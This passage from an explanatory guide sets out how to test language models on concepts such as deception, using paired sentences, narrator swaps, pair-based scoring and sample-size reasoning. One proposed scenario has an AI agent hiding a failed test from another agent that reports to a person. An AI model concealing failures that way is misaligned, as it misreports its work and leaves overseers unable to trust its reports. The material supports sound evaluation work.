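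### Tests to run before relying on a concept

The safest approach is to test each concept in the kinds of cases where a mistake would matter. A hospital worried about left–right errors can test the model on mirrored scans, and a company worried about deception can test it on scenarios in which the deceiver and the deceived are swapped.

Paired cases should differ in only one relation. The four sentences below also vary the grammar, which helps identify what a model is doing when it gets one wrong. The last two columns show how two shortcuts would do on the question "Who was the deceiver?"

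| Sentence | Deceiver | Picking the person named first | Picking the likelier culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The salesman deceived the customer | Salesman | Right | Right |
| The customer deceived the salesman | Customer | Right | Wrong |
| The salesman was deceived by the customer | Customer | Wrong | Wrong |
| The customer was deceived by the salesman | Salesman | Wrong | Right |

Both shortcuts score 50%, but they fail on different sentences. For yes-or-no questions, testers should count a pair as correct only if the model gets both members right. A model that always says yes would then score zero, and one that guesses would score 25%. When a task combines a picture and a sentence, testers should also check each separately, as Abtahi and Maksud did, to find out which one causes the errors.

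Changing the narrator tests whether a model's verdict depends on the facts or on who tells them. The tester can present the same event as told by each party and by a bystander, and ask the model each time who was at fault and whether the narrator was. The model should name the same person every time, so its answer about the narrator should change depending on who is narrating. Testers need to repeat each question to measure how often the model's answer changes even when the question is identical. They should also test the version that the public will use, given how much DeepSeek's answers differed between its app and its programming interface.

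Cases outside the training range are the hardest to design, because developers often don't know exactly what a model has seen. Testers can use invented verbs, or they can describe a new kind of deception without using the word "deception", such as one AI agent hiding a failed test from a second agent that has to report to a person. The tester should then put the model in the first agent's position and watch whether it hides the failure, because a model that recognises deception may still deceive.

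A model that gets 1% of cases wrong has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent cases without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 300 cases is therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but only for cases like those in the test. The error rate may be higher on cases that a system finds by searching for exceptions, so testers should also have people or other models look for cases where the concept fails.
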